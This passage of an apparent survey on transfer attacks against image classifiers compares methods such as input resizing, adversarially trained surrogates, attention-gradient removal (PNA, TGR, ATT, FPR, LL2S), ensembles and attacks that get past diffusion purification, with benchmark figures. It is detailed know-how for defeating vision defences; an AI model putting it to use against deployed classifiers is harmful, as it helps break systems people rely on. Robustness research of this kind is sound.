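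The attack also uses one draw per step, not an average over 20. A single draw has 20 times the variance of that average, which would put ViT-B/16's ratio at about 10 instead of 0.516. By that measure, resizing adds noise to ViT-B/16's gradient, yet it raised ViT-B/16's transfer rate by 13.2 points in the held-out test. Momentum averages gradients over steps, but it does so with and without resizing. Resizing probably also helps in another way, such as by making the perturbation less dependent on the exact position of the patch grid.

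Jiang and Chen report limits to their theory. It treats resizing as a fixed filter on the gradient, but the error of that approximation was larger than the original gradient. They used measured constants to predict the effect for seven new surrogates and were right for only two. They also expected an attack that randomly rescales the image's frequencies to steady the gradient, which would explain why added resizing harmed that attack most, but their measurements showed that the gradient became less steady.

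Measurements during the attack give some further support. Jiang and Chen recorded how well the signs of the surrogate's and target's gradients agreed at each of the ten steps. Across eight pairs of models, resizing changed the average agreement in the same direction as the transfer rate. The average over the whole attack weakly predicted which individual images would change outcome, but agreement at the clean image did not.

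### A probe for deciding when to resize

The theory predicts poorly for individual surrogates, but a simple rule based on gradient consistency does better on ImageNet. The attacker measures the surrogate's average consistency on a small set of images and turns resizing off if the average exceeds 0.92. Jiang and Chen fixed this threshold and recorded their predictions before attacking from seven new surrogates. The rule was right about the direction of resizing's effect for all seven, although for one robust model the measured loss of 0.8 points was within sampling error.

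The rule is less reliable elsewhere:

- On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it was right for only three of seven surrogates. No effect there exceeded 1.5 points, so there was little to predict.
- On CIFAR-10, two of the four standard surrogates exceed the threshold. Turning resizing off was the wrong choice for one of them and the right choice for the other.
- Applying the rule to each image separately cost 7.4 points for ViT-B/16 and 6.4 for ConvNeXt-B, compared with always resizing.
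- Salman's ResNet-50 with a training budget of 8/255 has a consistency of 0.80, so the rule wrongly turns resizing on.

The choice of targets could explain the absence of the Scissors Effect on CIFAR-100 as well as image size could. All the CIFAR-100 targets were adversarially trained, unlike the ImageNet ones. On CIFAR-10, resizing lowered a robust surrogate's score by 6.8 points against a standard VGG-16 but did not lower it against an adversarially trained target.

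An attacker who knows how the surrogate was trained gains nothing from the probe. Across 27 combinations of model and dataset, the probe and the rule "resize only for standard models" were each right 21 times. The probe might be useful for a downloaded model with an unknown history, but Jiang and Chen had no such model to test.

### Tuning the surrogate for transfer

Adversarial training is used to make the model robust, and better transfer is a by-product. Two methods in Wang and colleagues' benchmark change the surrogate's weights specifically to improve transfer.

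Distribution-relevant fine-tuning continues training the surrogate with an extra loss term that pulls the model's input gradient towards the direction in which real images of the given class become more common. An attack that moves against this gradient should push the image away from typical examples of its class, which ought to confuse any accurate classifier. Adversarial weight tuning instead uses the adversarial images to adjust the surrogate's weights, aiming for a smoother model and flatter loss maxima.

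The benchmark rates below are for ResNet-50 surrogates, with a budget of 16/255 and all 1,000 images counted.

| Method | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, surrogate unchanged | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| Random resizing, surrogate unchanged | 27.5% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial weight tuning | 60.0% | 81.3% | 50.5% |
| Distribution-relevant fine-tuning | 75.3% | 86.4% | 70.8% |

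Fine-tuning does better than weight tuning on all three targets, and the difference is greatest on the adversarially trained one. If that model's clean error is about 38%, fine-tuning fools it on roughly 53% of the images it had classified correctly, and weight tuning on roughly 20%. Fine-tuning is also more practical, because the attacker does the extra training once and can then use the surrogate for any number of images.

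Neither method makes ViT easier to fool than Swin. The odds of success on Swin are 2.1 times those on ViT after fine-tuning and 2.9 times after weight tuning, compared with 2.3 for plain MI-FGSM. If both methods smooth the surrogate, smoothness alone can't explain the reversal that Jiang and Chen found. Perhaps adversarial training removes more fine detail from the gradient, but nobody seems to have compared the spectra of all three kinds of surrogate.

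Weight tuning looked weaker than in the benchmark when Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested it on 500 images that all their models had classified correctly. It fooled ViT-B on 39.2% and Swin-B on 46.4% at 16/255, but only 3.0% and 7.0% at 4/255. Clean error explains little of the difference at 16/255, since the benchmark's ViT misclassifies at most 7.5% of the clean images. The image selection probably matters more, because four of their models were adversarially trained and make many errors, so requiring every model to be right leaves mostly easy images.

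Perturbations made on a standard surrogate can also transfer well if its architecture suits the target. On the same 500 images at 16/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues replaced the standard ResNet-50 surrogate with a standard ConvNeXt-B, which raised the OPS attack's success rate from 67.2% to 96.6% on Swin-B and from 65.0% to 92.8% on ViT-B. ConvNeXt-B shares Swin-B's patch size and layout, and its gradients are also steadier than ResNet-50's, so either property could be responsible.

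### Shared weaknesses of adversarially trained models

Perturbations made on a robust surrogate can fool standard models of every architecture tested. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' experiments, plain PGD at 16/255 on an adversarially trained Swin-B produced images that fooled standard models 79.0% of the time for ResNet-50, 68.0% for ConvNeXt-B, 71.4% for ViT-B and 95.6% for Swin-B. The same attack from a standard ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B on 3.0% of images.

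The two attacks have the same perturbation budget, so image damage from a large perturbation can't explain the difference between 71.4% and 3.0%. Targeted attacks also suggest that robust surrogates produce perturbations in directions the target models share. In Jiang and Chen's tests, plain MI-FGSM on Engstrom's robust ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on Swin-B for 2.7% of images, compared with 0.2% for the standard model. Springer and colleagues reached 36.0% on ViT-B/32 with a stronger attack.

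Wang, Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether adversarially trained models share weaknesses. They had found that gradients align between such models but hardly align between standard ones. The next table shows how often PGD perturbations transfer between four adversarially trained classifiers, first at 4/255 and then at 16/255. Where the surrogate and target are the same model, the attack is direct.

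| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% / 88.2% | 1.4% / 19.8% | 8.4% / 51.4% | 3.6% / 39.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% / 36.6% | 14.2% / 63.0% | 7.4% / 36.8% | 5.0% / 37.8% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% / 41.4% | 1.6% / 16.4% | 42.0% / 95.2% | 5.4% / 56.8% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% / 34.8% | 2.2% / 19.8% | 13.6% / 54.6% | 32.4% / 92.4% |

At 4/255, the average transfer rate is only 5.8%. But these robust models are hard to fool even directly, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide each transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. This ratio averages about 18% across the twelve pairs. PGD transfers from a standard ResNet-50 to the three other standard models on an average of 2.8% of images, although direct attacks on standard models nearly always succeed. A perturbation that works on one robust model is therefore much more likely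 to work on another than one would expect from the raw rates.

They also argue that transfer between robust models needs no special method, because OPS does hardly better than PGD at 4/255 (5.9% on average). That comparison is a little misleading because OPS is much weaker than PGD on the robust surrogate itself at this budget (13.4% against 32.2% on ResNet-50), so it has fewer successes that could transfer. At 16/255, OPS transfers better than PGD, with an average of 48.5% against 37.2%.

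Robust models can share weaknesses that standard models don't have. At 4/255, PGD attacks from the standard ResNet-50 fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, and the reverse attack succeeded on 5.6%. Attacks can thus transfer very poorly between models with the same architecture when only one was adversarially trained.

The robust models also reproduce part of the pattern among architectures. Perturbations from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 again fool ViT-B more often than Swin-B at both budgets. Dividing by the direct attack's rate reduces the gap but doesn't remove it. The especially high transfer between ViT-B and Swin-B at 16/255 (54.6% and 56.8%) is harder to interpret, because both models come from the same study of adversarial training for transformers, while ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B come from two other studies. The shared training recipe may explain this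 transfer just as well as the shared use of attention does. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B with the same recipe would help separate the two explanations.

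## Changing the surrogate's backward pass and combining surrogates

Adversarial training and fine-tuning change the surrogate's weights. An attacker can also keep the weights fixed and change how the attack computes gradients from them. Averaging gradients removes the variation between random draws, but not the surrogate's own bias, which is the same in every draw. If the attacker can guess which part of the network produces this bias, they may be able to reduce that part's influence directly. In a ViT, attention is usually suspected to be the source.

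### Two routes through an attention layer

Each attention layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side. In one head, let $Z$ hold the incoming tokens and let $V=ZW^V$ hold the content that each token passes on. The head computes

$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\!\Big(\frac{(ZW^Q)(ZW^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\Big),\qquad Z'=AV,$$

where the $W$ matrices are learned, $D_h$ is the head's width, and each row of $A$ contains one token's attention weights. By the product rule, a small change to the tokens affects the output in two ways:

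$$dZ'=A\,dV+(dA)\,V .$$

Suppose a token mixes two others, with contents 1 and 3, in equal parts, so the output is 2. A perturbation can raise the output to 2.2 by adding 0.2 to both contents or by moving a tenth of the total attention weight from the first token to the second. The second method depends on exactly how this model's $W^Q$ and $W^K$ compare tokens. Another ViT may extract similar content from each patch but distribute its attention differently, and a convolutional network has no attention weights to shift.

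Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, proposed removing the second route from the gradient. Their method, Pay No Attention (PNA), leaves the forward pass unchanged but sets $dA$ to zero in the backward pass. They tested it with I-FGSM on ViT-B/16, using 2,000 images and a budget of 16/255. They split the 12 attention layers into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping or skipping each group's attention gradients. Transfer to other transformers was worst when they kept all the attention gradients (29.9%) and best when they skipped them all (42.5%). Their later ablation gives 27.0% for the unmodified attack, so the size of the gain is a little uncertain.

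Wei and colleagues combined PNA with PatchOut, which applies the perturbation to a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step so that it doesn't rely on all patches acting together. They also added a loss term that rewards perturbations of greater Euclidean length. Its gradient points along the existing perturbation, so it discourages reversals, much as momentum does. In the ablation, PatchOut individually raised the attack success rate on transformers by 8.0 points, the length term by 10.8 and PNA by 15.5. Together they reached 59.2%.

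Momentum alone does nearly as well as the combined method on convolutional networks. In Wei and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM fooled normally trained convolutional networks on 35.6% of images, compared with 36.2% for the combined method without momentum. On other transformers, MI-FGSM reached only 49.1%. Adding the combined method to MI-FGSM raised its rates to 48.8% on convolutional networks and 59.7% on transformers. The gain over MI-FGSM, a sensible baseline, is therefore 11 to 13 points, much less than the 32-point gain over I-FGSM on transformers.

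### Reducing extreme gradients

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduces token gradient regularisation (TGR), which removes only the most extreme gradient values, whereas PNA discards the whole attention route. As the gradient travels back through each layer, TGR sets the largest and smallest entries in each channel to zero. In the attention map, it also sets the rows and columns containing those entries to zero. The reasoning is that a few tokens with extreme gradients reflect unstable, model-specific features and would otherwise dominate the update.

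TGR also multiplies the remaining gradients by 0.25 in the attention maps and the two-layer networks, and by 0.75 in the queries, keys and values. Zhang and colleagues report that the average gradient variance inside ViT-B/16 fell from 38.7 with MI-FGSM to 4.4 with TGR. But multiplying a gradient by 0.25 divides its variance by 16 without making its direction steadier, so the lower variance is weak evidence for their explanation.

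On four normally trained convolutional networks, TGR raised MI-FGSM's average transfer rate from 29.0% to 42.7%. Applying TGR only to the attention maps gave 38.1%, and only to the two-layer networks, 30.0%. Most of the gain therefore comes from attention, as expected if attention produces most of the bias. Variance tuning, which leaves the backward pass unchanged and averages over nearby images, reached 41.3% on the same networks but needs many more gradient computations.

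Adaptive token tuning (ATT) is gentler with extreme values. Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, object that the largest gradients may belong to important features, so ATT roughly halves them instead of deleting them. The exact factor for layer $l$ is

$$\gamma+\lambda\Big(1-\sqrt{\Phi_l/\Phi_{l+1}}\Big),$$

where $\Phi_l$ is the variance of the layer's token gradients, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.01$. The second term is meant to even out the variance between layers, but with so small a $\lambda$ it hardly matters. If one layer has four times the variance of the next, the factor changes only from 0.50 to 0.49. Ming and colleagues found that a larger $\lambda$ evened out the variance more without always improving transfer.

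ATT also removes the attention gradients in the deeper layers, where attention tends to be more model-specific, and weakens them in the shallower ones. Its version of PatchOut is more likely to drop patches that matter less to the surrogate's prediction, and it drops more patches as the attack proceeds. On the four convolutional networks that Zhang and colleagues used, the gradient changes alone gave an attack success rate of 49.8%. Adding random patch dropping raised the rate to 51.7%, and adding ATT's guided dropping instead raised it to 54.1%.

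### Changing the forward pass

PNA, TGR and ATT compute the surrogate's prediction in the usual way and change only the gradient (apart from the dropped patches). Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, change the prediction itself. Their method, FPR, replaces the attention map in five of ViT-B/16's 12 blocks with

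$$A'=\operatorname{softmax}(A\odot M),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries and each entry of $M$ is a random number between −24 and 26. Since $A$ has already been through a softmax, its entries are small. If a token spreads its attention evenly over all 197 tokens, each entry is about 0.005, the products lie between −0.12 and 0.13, and the new weights are still nearly equal. An entry of 0.3 becomes a score between −7.2 and 7.8, so that link can either dominate the row or almost vanish. In effect, FPR flattens diffuse attention and randomises strong links, which makes it hard for a perturbation to depend on any one of them.

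The second part of FPR adds momentum to the tokens. Each attention and two-layer block outputs

$$\hat E_t=0.3\,\hat E_{t-1}+0.8\,E_t ,$$

where $E_t$ is its normal output at attack step $t$. The current output has a weight of 0.8, the previous one 0.24 and the one before that 0.072.

Ren and colleagues argue that the random attention also weakens the attention gradients, as PNA does, because a softmax responds little when its weights are close to zero or one. Weaker gradients can't be the main reason the random attention works, because in their comparison on the same five blocks it gave an average rate of 80.3%, while removing the attention gradients altogether gave 60.6%. Changing the prediction evidently helps in some other way, perhaps by making the surrogate act like a slightly different model at each step.

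Token momentum and random attention work about equally well alone. On six convolutional networks, MI-FGSM's average success rate rose from 50.2% to 78.4% with random attention, 79.6% with token momentum and 83.8% with both, which is the full FPR method. Adding variance tuning to FPR lowered the rate to 81.7%, while adding an attack that transforms each block of the image differently raised it to 90.4%. This may be because FPR already removes much of the noise that variance tuning removes by averaging over nearby points, whereas image transformations have a separate effect.

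### Using a ViT's redundant parts

A ViT can lose some of its tokens, heads or neurons with little effect on accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, use this redundancy to produce many variants of the surrogate that still classify well. A perturbation that works on all of them should depend less on any particular part. Their method, which the benchmark of Wang and colleagues lists as LL2S, draws on several changes:

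- It sets a random share of the attention scores to zero before the softmax. This doesn't cut the links, because a score of zero still receives some weight, but it removes the model's preference for one token over another.
- It swaps attention patterns between heads while leaving each head's content in place.
- It adds some tokens from the clean image to each block, which limits how far the perturbed representation can drift.
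- It averages several copies of the two-layer network, each with different neurons switched off.
- It appends extra tokens trained to keep the surrogate's loss low under attack.

The extra tokens substitute for adversarial training and take less compute to train, because the model's own weights stay fixed. Training 400 tokens separately for each image raised the average attack success rate over eight models from 54.1% to 68.3%. That average includes ViT-B/16, which the attack nearly always fools. Training one set of 400 tokens and reusing it for every image raised the rate slightly further, to 69.8%, but reusable sets of 1 to 50 tokens lowered it to below 30%.

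LL2S learns during the attack which changes to use in each block. It starts with random probabilities and raises the probability of changes that lead to a high loss. This loss is computed on the surrogate, so it doesn't directly measure transfer.

### Rates from a ViT surrogate

The benchmark includes all these methods but not the baseline of an unmodified attack from ViT, which Liu and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both report. All three studies use ten steps and a budget of 16/255, but they don't all use the same 1,000 images. The benchmark doesn't specify the size of its Swin, while the other two studies tested Swin-T.

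| Attack from ViT | Swin, Wang and colleagues | Swin-T, Liu and colleagues | Swin-T, Ren and colleagues | ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, unmodified | – | 55.0% | 54.9% | – | 39.4% |
| PNA with PatchOut | 64.2% | – | 74.7% | 47.3% | – |
| TGR | 75.1% | 74.5% | 81.1% | 57.9% | 53.4% |
| ATT | 81.6% | – | – | 61.1% | – |
| FPR | 71.0% | 71.0% | 88.5% | 56.6% | 52.3% |
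| LL2S | 92.7% | 93.5% | – | 76.8% | 77.7% |

The baseline of about 55% on Swin and 39% on ResNet-50 is probably close to what the benchmark would have measured. For the three attacks that Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both tested, the rates differ by less than one point on Swin and by at most 4.5 points on ResNet-50. This agreement also suggests that the benchmark's Swin is Swin-T. Against this baseline, PNA with PatchOut gains roughly 8 or 9 points on each target, and LL2S gains 37 or 38.

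FPR's position is much less certain. It did best in Ren and colleagues' tests, but it ranks below TGR on both targets in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The images and model weights can hardly explain the difference, because the unmodified attack scores almost the same in both sets of tests, so the attacks' settings or code are more likely causes. Ren and colleagues tuned FPR for each surrogate and left the competing methods at their defaults, which would favour FPR, but their rates for TGR and PNA are also higher than the benchmark's.

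None of these methods brings the rate on ResNet-50 much closer to the rate on Swin. The gap is 15.6 points for the unmodified attack, and in the benchmark it ranges from 14.4 points for FPR to 20.5 for ATT. Weakening the attention gradients thus seems to make the perturbations less specific to the individual ViT, but not especially suited to convolutional networks.

General-purpose gradient averaging is also competitive. In Liu and colleagues' tests, PGN, which averages gradients from pairs of nearby points, reached 80.0% on Swin-T and 68.9% on ResNet-50 with an ordinary ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, second only to LL2S. It beat TGR and FPR on both targets, though it used perhaps 40 times as many gradient computations as they did.

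### Swin-T as the surrogate

Liu and colleagues also attacked from Swin-T, which fills part of a gap in the published rates.

| Surrogate | Attack | ResNet-50 | The other transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | MI-FGSM | 39.4% | 55.0% (Swin-T) |
| ViT-B/16 | Variance tuning | 50.3% | 68.1% (Swin-T) |
| ViT-B/16 | PGN | 68.9% | 80.0% (Swin-T) |
| ViT-B/16 | LL2S | 77.7% | 93.5% (Swin-T) |
| Swin-T | MI-FGSM | 28.8% | 21.3% (ViT-B/16) |
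| Swin-T | Variance tuning | 49.9% | 46.3% (ViT-B/16) |
| Swin-T | PGN | 78.5% | 77.7% (ViT-B/16) |
| Swin-T | LL2S | 85.2% | 85.4% (ViT-B/16) |

With the plain attack, Swin-T looks like a very poor surrogate. Its 21.3% on ViT-B/16 may be almost entirely clean error, since ViT-B/16 misclassified 19.2% of the unperturbed validation images in Jiang and Chen's pool. With PGN, transfer between the two transformers is nearly the same in both directions. Swin-T also becomes the better surrogate for ResNet-50 and beats ViT-B/16 by 9 to 12 points on the three other convolutional targets.

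Averaging helps Swin-T more than it helps ViT-B/16, as expected if Swin-T's gradient is as noisy as Swin-B's. These rates don't establish how well Swin-B would do.

### Changing the gradient of a convolutional surrogate

Methods for convolutional surrogates also weaken some of the gradient's routes. A ResNet block computes $z_{i+1}=z_i+f_i(z_i)$, where $f_i$ is its stack of convolutions and $z_i$ reaches the output through the shortcut. The skip gradient method (SGM) multiplies the gradient through the convolutions by a factor $\gamma$ below one:

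$$\frac{\partial z_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\ \longrightarrow\ I+\gamma\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i}.$$

The effect compounds across blocks, so with $\gamma=0.5$, a route through the convolutions of all 16 blocks in ResNet-50 has 1/65,536 of its original weight, while a route through the shortcuts keeps its full weight. The attack therefore concentrates on simpler features, which different networks are more likely to share. In the benchmark, SGM raises MI-FGSM's rate from 14.5% to 18.9% on ViT and from 28.1% to 41.9% on Swin.

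SGM can also use a ViT's shortcuts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests from ViT-B/16, it raised the average success rate on seven other transformers from 49.9% to 58.9%, but slightly lowered the rate on four convolutional networks, from 29.0% to 27.8%. PNA raised the rate on those convolutional networks to 38.8%. Evidently, favouring shortcuts in general is not enough to improve transfer to a different architecture, and removing the attention gradients, as PNA does, helps more.

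Another method, the backward propagation attack, changes how the gradient passes through max-pooling and ReLU, which both block part of it. ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, so the attack replaces ReLU's derivative with a smoother one. It also shares the pooling gradient among all the values in each neighbourhood. The attack reaches 41.4% on ViT and 65.3% on Swin in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, far more than SGM. An earlier attack that lets the gradient pass through ReLU but leaves the pooling unchanged reaches only 18.9% and 37.2%. Max-pooling may therefore be an important source of ResNet-50's bias, which would fit the evidence that max-pooling adds fine patterns to the gradient. However, the two attacks also treat ReLU differently, so a test that changes only the pooling would be more convincing.

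Wu and Luo's feature permutation attack (2025) tries to make a convolutional surrogate behave more like a transformer. It moves values to different positions within selected channels of the surrogate's feature maps, so the next convolution combines values from distant parts of the image. A convolutional network normally does this only after many layers. The permutation imitates attention's long-range mixing without adding weights or arithmetic. Wu and Luo report gains of up to about 15 percentage points on ViT targets. Their plain attacks fooled ViT-B on under 7% of images, so even a gain of that size would leave most images correctly classified.

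Shuffling may help for a reason unrelated to attention. An attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the input image reaches 54.3% on ViT in the benchmark without changing the network. Both attacks stop the perturbation from relying on an exact arrangement of details. Permuting values only within small neighbourhoods could separate the two explanations, because it adds similar randomness without long-range mixing.

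### Several surrogates from one family

An attacker can also compute the perturbation on several models at once, by averaging their probabilities, their raw class scores or their losses. Averaging the losses gives the gradient

$$g=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\nabla_xJ_k(x,y),$$

where the weights $w_k$ usually equal $1/K$. Quirks that only one of the $K$ models has then count for less, but a preference that all of them share remains.

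The benchmark combines ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-V2 and InceptionV3. MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 alone fools Swin 28.1% of the time and ViT 14.5% of the time, and the four-network ensemble raises these rates to 65.3% and 32.2%. The odds of fooling Swin are 2.3 times those of fooling ViT with one surrogate and 4.0 times with four. Adding convolutional networks therefore improves the attack more against Swin, which was already easier to fool.

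The earlier noise calculation can illustrate why. Divide the squared bias into a part $b_f^2$ that the whole family shares and a part $b_m^2$ that is specific to each model. For $K$ surrogates from one family, the cosine between the averaged gradient and the part that all classifiers share is

$$\cos=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b_f^2+(b_m^2+\sigma^2)/K}} .$$

With $b_f^2=3$, $b_m^2=1$ and $\sigma=3$, the cosine is 0.27 for one surrogate and 0.39 for four from the same family, and adding more from that family can never raise it above 0.5. If two of the four came from a second family whose bias pointed in an unrelated direction, the family term would halve and the cosine would be 0.45. Mixing families would help even more against a target from one of the two, because the target would share part of that bias.

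Adjusting the weights $w_k$ during the attack has done little to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues report rates on ViT of 31.5% to 33.0% for three methods that use adaptive weighting or related techniques, 23.9% for a fourth, and 32.2% for equal weights. These results hardly support their conclusion that such methods beat equal weights. A method that samples many versions of a surrogate from a single fine-tuning run does much better, reaching 53.7% on ViT and 82.1% on Swin, but OPS reaches 90.6% and 96.3% from one ResNet-50.

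The plain combination almost never works for targeted attacks on transformers. In the benchmark, it makes ViT predict the chosen label on none of the images and Swin on 0.9% of them.

### Defences that mix convolutional networks and ViTs

Poor transfer between model families once looked like a possible defence. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) measured transfer between ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional networks pre-trained on a larger image collection. For each pair, it used 1,000 images that both models classified correctly and kept the best result from FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM. The perturbation budget on ImageNet was about 16/255.

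| Surrogate | On ViT-B/16 | On ResNet-50 | On BiT-R50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 44.0% | 40.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | 43.7% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | – | 55.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 89.4% | 54.1% |
| BiT-R50 | 9.8% | 24.7% | – |

Perturbations from ViT-B/16 fool ResNet-50 almost twice as often as perturbations from ResNet-50 fool ViT-B/16. The benchmark showed a similar imbalance but used different attacks in each direction. Here both directions used the same attacks and clean error doesn't contribute to the difference, so the imbalance must come from the models.

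Architecture family alone doesn't determine the transfer rate. ViT-B/16 is a better surrogate for ResNet-50 than BiT-R50 is, although BiT-R50 is a convolutional network of similar size. Differences in training may explain this.

Mahmood and colleagues then built a defence that chooses at random between a large ViT and a large BiT model for each image. An attack made on the ViT alone fools the ViT on every image but transfers to the BiT model on only 26.3%. Against this attack, the defence would fail on 63.15% of images on average, and the remaining 36.85% might look like a gain in robustness.

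An attacker who knows both models can easily avoid this. The self-attention gradient attack (SAGA) adds the two models' gradients at every step:

$$G=\alpha_k\nabla_xJ_k+\alpha_v\,\phi_v\odot\nabla_xJ_v .$$

The subscript $k$ stands for the convolutional network and $v$ for the ViT, and the $\alpha$ values balance the two. The map $\phi_v$ combines attention across all the ViT's layers and gives more weight to the pixels the ViT attends to. SAGA succeeded against the defence on 91.8% of ImageNet images, 84.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images. So for most images there is a perturbation that fools both families, even though an attack on one model rarely finds it. SAGA used the gradients of the same two models it was trying to fool, so this isn't a transfer result.

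The defence did better when the attacker had no access to the models' gradients. Against an attack that sent up to 10,000 queries per image, it raised accuracy on perturbed ImageNet images by 32.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker that labelled the whole training set by querying the defence, then trained a ViT-B/32 surrogate on those labels. The defence still classified 57% of the perturbed images correctly, 26.2 points more than a single model. Some of the protection against query-based attacks may come from the random choice, since the same image can receive different answers.

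Newer attacks have weakened the assumption behind such defences. If a defence chose at random between the benchmark's ViT and VGG-16, MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 would fool it on 36.2% of images on average, and OPS from the same surrogate on 94.7%. The budget makes a large difference, however. At 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues' OPS images from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B on 8.2% of images and ConvNeXt-B on 21.8%, so a random choice between those two would fail on only 15.0%.

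## Putting purification inside the optimisation

One defence against transferred perturbations is to choose at random between a convolutional network and a ViT. Other defences leave the classifier unchanged and clean each image with a purifier before classifying it. An attacker can respond by running a similar purifier during the attack, so that the perturbation has to survive it. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (Lei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also helps perturbations transfer from ViT-B/16 to Swin-B, with and without a purifier protecting Swin-B.

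### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise from images. It normally generates pictures by starting from pure noise, but a defence can start from a noisy version of a real image instead:

1. **Add noise up to a chosen time $s$.** The defence computes $x_s=\sqrt{a_s}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_s}\,n$, where $n$ is Gaussian noise and $a_s$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $s$ runs from 0 to 1,000.
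2. **Denoise.** The network estimates the noise in $x_s$, and the defence uses this estimate to compute a slightly less noisy image. It repeats this until it reaches time 0.
3. **Classify.** An ordinary classifier labels the result.

On the usual noise schedule, the noise at $s=150$ has a standard deviation of about 59 brightness steps, compared with at most 16 for a typical perturbation. The noise hides most of the perturbation along with the image's fine detail. The network then fills in detail typical of the clean images it was trained on. Nie and colleagues, who introduced DiffPure, the best-known version, proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images become more alike as the defence adds noise. But too much noise destroys the content needed for classification. Kang, Song and Li (2023) found in *DiffAttack* that a moderate amount works best, because more noise lowers accuracy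 on clean images and less makes the defence easier to attack.

Purification works well against attacks computed without it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues put DiffPure in front of a standard ResNet-50 and tested it on 500 images that the unprotected network classified correctly. PGD perturbations with a budget of 4/255, computed on the same ResNet-50, fooled the unprotected network every time. With DiffPure, the error rate was 6.0% on the perturbed images and 4.8% on the clean ones.

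Attacking the purifier and classifier together is much harder than attacking a classifier alone. DiffPure can run hundreds of denoising steps through a network with tens of layers, so the gradient has to pass through thousands of layers. Kang and colleagues explain that the gradient may vanish or explode, that storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory, and that the random noise makes the gradient unstable. They reduce memory use by recomputing one segment of the process at a time. They also add a loss at intermediate times that pushes the denoised image away from the noisy one. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, their attack lowered the defended models' accuracy by over 10 percentage points more than earlier attacks. The attack had full access to the defence, so this isn't a transfer result.

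### DiffPGD

Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, used the purifier to make perturbations look more natural. Their method, DiffPGD, purifies the current image at every step and raises the surrogate's loss on the purified version. If $P$ is the purifier and $f$ the surrogate, the objective is

$$\max_{x'}\ J\big(f(P(x')),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

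By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$D_P^{\top}\,\nabla J\big(P(x')\big),$$

where $D_P$ contains the derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input. To keep the cost manageable, DiffPGD uses light purification. It reduces the 1,000 noise levels to 50 and goes up only two or three of them, to about $s=40$ or $60$.

Xue and colleagues tested the perturbed images on classifiers protected by a somewhat stronger purifier that goes up five levels. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, DiffPGD raised the success rate from 35% to 88% on purified ResNet-50 and from 18% to 38% on purified ResNet-101. The much larger gain on ResNet-50 suggests that the perturbation still depends heavily on the particular classifier.

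They also offer a cheaper version that replaces $D_P$ with a constant. Since the sign step ignores a positive constant, the update becomes

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\nabla J\big(P(x_t)\big)\Big).$$

The attack still runs the purifier but no longer computes gradients through it. It takes the surrogate's gradient at the purified image and applies it to the unpurified one. With ten steps and three denoising operations per step, this cut the time per image from about 10 seconds to 5 and the memory from about 20 gigabytes to 4. This version also looks much like the gradient-averaging attacks, because each step computes the gradient at a randomly altered image close to the current one.

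Lei and colleagues used approximate gradients in their DiffPGD baseline, which could understate what full gradients achieve. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared the two approaches at 4/255, with a purifier that adds noise up to $s=150$. With full gradients, DiffPGD fooled ResNet-50 behind DiffPure on 49.0% of images. An attack that ignored the purifier's derivatives reached 15.8%, even though it averaged over several noise draws. The approximation seems to weaken the attack less when purification is light. On purified ResNet-101, the approximate version gained 19 points over PGD in Lei and colleagues' tests, close to the 20 points Xue and colleagues report.

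### ScorePGD and U-ScorePGD

Lei and colleagues suspected that DiffPGD transfers well because it uses knowledge of what noisy images look like, and that it doesn't need the denoising. They therefore replaced the diffusion model with a classifier $g$, trained on noisy images, that also takes the noise level $s$ as input. Dhariwal and Nichol had released such a classifier for ImageNet to steer a diffusion model towards a chosen class.

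Their attack, ScorePGD, adds fresh noise to the current image at each step and lowers the log-probability that $g$ gives to the correct label:

$$\min_{x'}\ \log g\big(y\mid x'_s,s\big),\qquad x'_s=\sqrt{a_s}\,x'+\sqrt{1-a_s}\,n .$$

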